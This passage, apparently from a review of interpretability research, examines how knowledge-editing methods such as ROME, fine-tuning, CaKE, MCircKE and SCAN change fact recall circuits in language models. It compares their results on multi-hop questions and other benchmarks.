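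In a few chosen cases, Huang and colleagues also corrected an error in a 410-million-parameter model by running only a circuit. They chose the number of edges that most favoured the rare answer, and the circuit then gave that answer although the full model did not. The model therefore contained the information needed for the right answer, but the deleted edges did not necessarily cause the error, because the circuit was selected to favour the rare answer. Huang and colleagues describe the corrections as specific to individual prompts and say that the method still needs a general evaluation. It would be useful to test whether the same edges also correct errors on other prompts without spoiling the answers that the full model gets right.

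## Editing facts with the circuit in view

Knowledge editing changes one fact in a trained model without retraining the rest. If a circuit shows how the model recalls a fact, it might also show what to change. Yao and colleagues examined how two editing methods affect a circuit, and later researchers have used circuits to design new methods.

### Two ways to change an MLP

Yao and colleagues compared ROME, a method from Meng and colleagues, with FT-M, a form of fine-tuning. Both change the weights of a single MLP layer.

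ROME treats the MLP's second matrix, W, as a memory. Let k be the activations of the layer's neurons at the subject's last token, and let v be an output vector that would make the model give the new answer. ROME finds v by gradient descent and then changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (v − Wk) · qᵀ, with qᵀk = 1

Multiplying W′ by k gives v, so the layer now outputs v for this subject. The added term is one column times one row, so it is a rank-one change. For another subject, with activations k₂, the output changes by (v − Wk) times the number qᵀk₂. ROME chooses q using activation statistics from many other subjects, so that this number is usually small. If it is 0.02, the other subject receives 2% of the edit. The number could be much larger for a subject whose activations are similar to k.

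FT-M trains the MLP layer by ordinary gradient descent until the new answer is likely after the prompt. Its loss counts only the answer's tokens and has no term that limits the change to the subject.

### The same answer by different routes

Yao and colleagues use the example "Platform Controller Hub was created by", which GPT-2 should complete with "Intel". Before the edit, the probability of "Intel" is close to zero. The mover head L15H3, which brings information from the subject to the last token, attends to "controller" and outputs that word.

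After the ROME edit, the same head outputs "Intel", which reaches the top rank by layer 15. ROME changed only what the head reads at the subject, not the head's weights. After FT-M on layer 0, the edited MLP's output alone gives "Intel" a logit above 10, so the answer does not need this route. Yao and colleagues saw the same contrast when they edited layers 6, 12 and 18 of GPT-2 medium. With FT-M, the new answer's rank improved abruptly at the edited layer, while with ROME it peaked a few layers later.

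After either edit, the model also tended to answer "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server. An easy explanation for FT-M is that the two prompts end in similar words, and an MLP that has learned to write "Intel" after "created by" may do so for any subject. ROME's error must have another cause, perhaps that the edited subject and "Windows Server", both computing terms, produce similar activations.

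Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, tested 120 edits in GPT-2 XL. Fine-tuning layer 0 produced the new answer for 97% of the original prompts but only 9% of paraphrases, while ROME produced it for 100% of the originals and 80% of paraphrases. The methods differed mainly in how well the edit carried over to paraphrases, since they did similar damage to unrelated facts, preserving them in 80% of cases with fine-tuning and 86% with ROME. This fits the idea that ROME attaches the new answer to the subject, while fine-tuning attaches it to the phrasing.

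Cao and colleagues also measured how much each layer's attention and MLP added to the log-probability of the old and new answers, before and after the edit. They did this for ROME, fine-tuning, MEMIT (which spreads a ROME-like edit over several layers) and a method that only puts the new fact in the prompt. In both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, attention in the middle and later layers supplied most of the increase for the new answer. Attention and MLPs both lowered the log-probability of the old answer.

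This is almost unavoidable for ROME and MEMIT, because they change vectors at the subject, and only attention can carry information from there to the last token. The result for fine-tuning is more surprising, since in Yao and colleagues' example the edited MLP writes the answer directly. The two studies used different measures, and possibly different kinds of fine-tuning, so it is unclear how generally FT-M works this way.

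### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Hase and colleagues had already found that causal tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit. One reason is that ROME works at nearly every layer. In GPT-J, it achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last.

Because replacing a fact might be the wrong task to compare with tracing, they also tried four others: erasing a fact, strengthening it, changing the answer to whatever the model outputs when noise is added to the subject, and forcing the right answer despite that noise. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained. The relationship was strongest for the last task, which copies the set-up of causal tracing and has little practical use.

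They suggest that an edit can override what other layers add. The residual stream is a sum, so a large enough vector from one layer can outweigh the contributions of five or ten others. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. Yao and colleagues interpret their own results similarly, suggesting that edits may add a signal to the circuit without changing the stored fact.

Hase and colleagues tested layers, but the argument also applies to circuits. A circuit shows the route the answer currently takes to the output. An edit can succeed anywhere a new signal can join that route, including at points outside the circuit. So there is little reason to expect a circuit to predict whether an edit works on its own prompt. It may be more useful for predicting which other questions the edit will affect, because that depends on whether they use the vectors the edit changed.

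Cao and colleagues instead chose where to edit by looking at where successful edits take effect. Their method, MEGA, shifts the model's activations in the middle and later layers without changing its weights. On simple edits in GPT-2 XL, MEGA averaged 0.96 over five measures, compared with 0.93 for SAKE, a similar method that changes only the final layer. On a harder dataset that includes multi-step questions, the two tied at 0.50, and in LLaMA2-7B, ROME scored higher than MEGA (0.50 to 0.42). The choice of location seems to have mattered only a little.

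### Questions that need the edited fact

Yao and colleagues edited a model to change the home country of the fashion designer Thierry Mugler from France to China. They then asked it for the official currency of his home country, a multi-hop question that requires combining two facts. The unedited model had given the correct answer, but the edited one output "China". It also output "China" when asked for the country's capital. A mover head that had extracted the answer to the whole question now extracted "China". The edit was too strong because it attached "China" to Mugler regardless of the question.

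An edit can also fail to carry over to related facts. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) edited models to change the citizenship of the baseball player Eddie Mathews from the United States to the United Kingdom. The edited models gave the new country when asked directly, but still answered Washington, D.C. when asked for the capital of his country.

To find out why, the researchers studied how the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B complete prompts like "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is". Early layers work out the country at the end of the phrase that describes it. Attention then moves the country to the last token of the prompt, where later layers look up its capital. When the researchers replaced the country at that token with another one, the answer changed to match in 85% of cases in LLaMA3 and 97% in Qwen. Replacing the relation,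 such as "capital", worked in only about 56% of cases in both models, so the evidence for how they handle the relation is weaker.

The models often failed on such two-step questions even though they could recall each fact separately. When LLaMA3 answered correctly, the researchers could detect the country at the last token 68% of the time, first at layer 13 on average. When the model never used the second fact, they detected the country only 18% of the time, and at layer 21. That may be too late for the layers that would look up the capital.

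If this account is right, ROME should work better when the new fact is the first step of a multi-hop question, because ROME changes an early layer and the model looks up the second fact after that layer. WISE, which adds an alternative MLP to a late layer, should work better when the new fact is the second step. The table gives the accuracy on multi-hop questions.

| Method | Model | New fact is the first step | New fact is the second step |
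|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | LLaMA3-8B | 16.7% | 7.8% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.6% | 8.3% |
| WISE | LLaMA3-8B | 49.9% | 67.4% |
| WISE | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 33.6% |

All four comparisons go in the predicted direction, although the difference for ROME in Qwen is small. So we can learn something about edits by analyzing the route that we could not learn from causal tracing. But ROME does badly even when the new fact comes first, so the timing of the two steps cannot be its main problem.

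### Shared circuits and shortcuts

Yao and colleagues (2024) also measured how much of a single-hop circuit reappears in the multi-hop one. They divided the number of shared nodes (or edges) by the number in the single-hop circuit. The last row is for a relation that merges both steps, as "mother tongue" merges "hometown" and "language".

| Single-hop circuit | Nodes also in the multi-hop circuit | Edges also in the multi-hop circuit |
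|---|---|---|
| First step | 83.33% | 63.20% |
| Second step | 70.27% | 45.27% |
| Merged relation | 71.42% | 49.42% |

The edge figures are more informative, because a multi-hop circuit of 500 edges in GPT-2 medium would contain only about 0.2% of another circuit's edges by chance. However, some of the shared edges probably help with almost any prompt, and the prompts have words in common. A comparison with an unrelated question would have been useful.

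Yao and colleagues then deleted the first step from the prompt, leaving a phrase such as "the official currency of Thierry Mugler". GPT-2 and TinyLLaMA could still give the right answer. This suggests that the models may have learned a direct association between Mugler and the French currency, so they would not need to work out his country. If so, an edit to his country would leave that association in place.

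Another possibility is that the model fills in the missing step. Yao, Fang and colleagues tested this in LLaMA3-8B. They selected questions that the model could answer without the first step, then edited the fact that belonged there. A pure shortcut should keep producing the old answer, but the model gave the new one in about 65% of cases. The other 35% could be shortcuts or failed edits. The selected questions were probably unusually easy to update, because the same model, edited with the same method (AlphaEdit), answered only about 10% of multi-hop questions correctly on a standard benchmark.

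### Training the model to use the new fact

CaKE, the editing method that Yao, Fang and colleagues propose, trains a model on examples that require the new fact at different stages of the calculation. Suppose that the new fact is that a certain person is a citizen of Japan. Besides plain statements of this, the training data includes two kinds of puzzle:

- Three people wear red, blue and green clothes, and the person in question wears green. What is the citizenship of the person in green? The model has to identify the person before it can recall the new fact, so it should need the fact in later layers.
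- A book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72. Which page shows the person's country of citizenship? Here the model has to recall the new fact and then use it in another step.

The invented details keep other facts that the test needs out of the training data. The researchers train low-rank adapters on the MLPs in every layer. They report that another language model wrote all the examples for about $20.

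CaKE was tested on MQuAKE, a benchmark of edits followed by questions with two to four steps. These accuracies are for MQuAKE-CF, one of the benchmark's three versions. IFMET edits both early and late MLPs, and "plain adapters" are trained in the same general way as CaKE, but on the bare new fact.

| Method | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 11.5% | 11.1% | – |
| ROME | 17.6% | 10.7% | – |
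| WISE | 24.0% | 9.8% | – |
| IFMET | 23.2% | 25.7% | – |
| Plain adapters | 27.6% | 24.9% | 53.2% |
| CaKE | 57.3% | 61.4% | 65.4% |

Yao, Fang and colleagues report an average improvement of 20%. CaKE outperforms the best competing method by an average of about 22 percentage points across all three versions and three models. The margin is smallest in the 70-billion-parameter model, at 4 to 13 points.

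CaKE does not locate a circuit for the fact it edits. Its advantage over plain adapters therefore comes mostly from the added examples. The circuit analysis inspired those examples, but any exercises that make the model reason with the new fact might have worked as well. Training on the same number of ordinary multi-step questions could test this. The new country has a higher logit at the last token after a CaKE edit than after MEMIT or AlphaEdit, but we would expect the same from any training that made the model answer correctly.

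### Restricting the edit to a circuit

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, use a circuit directly. Their method, MCircKE, has three steps:

1. Join the original facts into a multi-hop prompt, such as one that asks who leads the country of which Fernando Santos is a citizen. Make a corrupted prompt by replacing Santos with Lionel Messi.
2. Score the edges with EAP-IG and keep the top ones (4,000 in GPT-2 Large).
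3. Train low-rank adapters on the new fact, but only in the parts of heads and MLPs that belong to this circuit.

Zhao and colleagues also ran MCircKE with CaKE's examples, so readers can compare the effects of the circuit and the data. The table shows multi-hop accuracy on the second version of MQuAKE-CF.

| What the researchers trained | CaKE's examples | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
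| The full model (plain adapters) | No | 24.1% | 25.6% |
| MLPs in every layer (CaKE) | Yes | 35.0% | 40.5% |
| The circuit (MCircKE) | No | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| The circuit (MCircKE) | Yes | 47.3% | 49.4% |

Compared with plain adapters, CaKE's examples add 11 to 15 points, and using the circuit adds 23 to 26. When the circuit is used, the examples no longer help with multi-hop questions, but they still improve direct recall of the new fact. Taken at face value, these results mean the circuit matters more than the examples.

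MCircKE uses information that plain adapters lack. It finds the circuit with a prompt that joins the edited fact to the other facts in its chain, and the test questions are about such chains. In practice, someone who corrects a fact does not know which questions people will ask later. A fairer test would use one chain to find the circuit and a different chain for the questions.

The control experiments leave a similar doubt. In 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large, MCircKE reached 67.7% accuracy on multi-hop questions, compared with 39.3% for updating everything, 26.0% for updating only the MLPs and 15.1% for updating a random set of edges. The random-edge result is puzzling because several thousand random edges should touch nearly all of the model's 720 heads and 36 MLPs, so the result should resemble updating everything. Updating random edges also failed to teach the fact itself in most cases,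 with 26.4% accuracy on single-hop questions, so it is an easy control to beat.

A circuit for a different fact would be a better comparison. Zhao and colleagues found that circuits for different cases overlap far more than random sets do, and they suggest reusing circuits to save time. If a borrowed circuit worked just as well, the benefit would come from training a generally useful part of the model, and there would be no need to find a circuit for each fact.

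The advantage is also smaller in GPT-J, where MCircKE scored 59.3% and CaKE 56.3%. In Qwen2.5-7B, MCircKE scored 46.2%, ROME 39.0% and CaKE 35.4%. Yao, Fang and colleagues reported 63.1% for CaKE and 8.8% for ROME on the same version of the benchmark, using the instruction-tuned Qwen model. The two papers rank ROME and CaKE in opposite order. The results evidently depend a lot on the model version or on how researchers set up each method, so a ten-point lead in one paper is not yet strong evidence that one method is better.

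*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) edits both "value" neurons, which promote the answer, and "query" neurons, which activate the value neurons. It reports higher multi-hop accuracy than an earlier editor, by 9.44% in GPT-J and 37.46% in Qwen3-8B. Leaving out the value layers reduced performance by 40.45%, and leaving out the query layers by 16.51%. This supports the general idea that an edit should cover more than one stage of recall, but it doesn't support any particular map of the stages.

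### Editing sparse features

*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) builds the circuit from the sparse features of a transcoder instead of from heads and MLPs. It finds the features that lead to the old answer, selects those active at the subject's last token, and changes the vectors these features write. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds the difference between the changed and original vectors to the residual stream only when a new prompt activates enough of the same features.

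They applied 1,000 edits in a row, which is much harder than the single edits described so far. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on the CounterFact dataset:

| Method | New answer given | Also on paraphrases | Other facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 9.3% | 5.4% | 0.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 91.9% | 25.9% | 74.5% |
| GRACE | 100% | 0.7% | 100% |
| SCAN | 100% | 98.3% | 93.0% |

SCAN also preserved performance on six general benchmarks after 3,000 edits, while MEMIT's accuracy fell towards zero. Not all of this is due to the circuit. Like SCAN, GRACE leaves the weights unchanged and makes its changes only when a prompt resembles a stored one, and it preserves other facts even better. Unlike GRACE, SCAN can recognise paraphrases.

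The whole circuit did not reliably show which fact a prompt was about. In Qwen3-8B, the features for a prompt had an average overlap of 0.26 with those for a paraphrase, but 0.30 with those for a prompt about a different subject. Many features represented general ideas, such as two language features that were active for the mother tongues of both Thomas Joannes Stieltjes and Arend Lijphart. This fits the earlier evidence that circuits for different tasks share many components. When Liu and colleagues kept only the features active at the subject's last token, the overlap rose to 0.59 for paraphrases and fell to 0.16 for different subjects.

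SCAN may therefore respond to the subject more than to the fact. CounterFact tests for side effects with questions about other subjects, so it would miss an edit to Stieltjes's mother tongue that also changed the answer to a question about his profession. Liu and colleagues did not report multi-hop results either, so it is unknown whether SCAN's edits would carry over to the multi-hop questions that ROME gets wrong.
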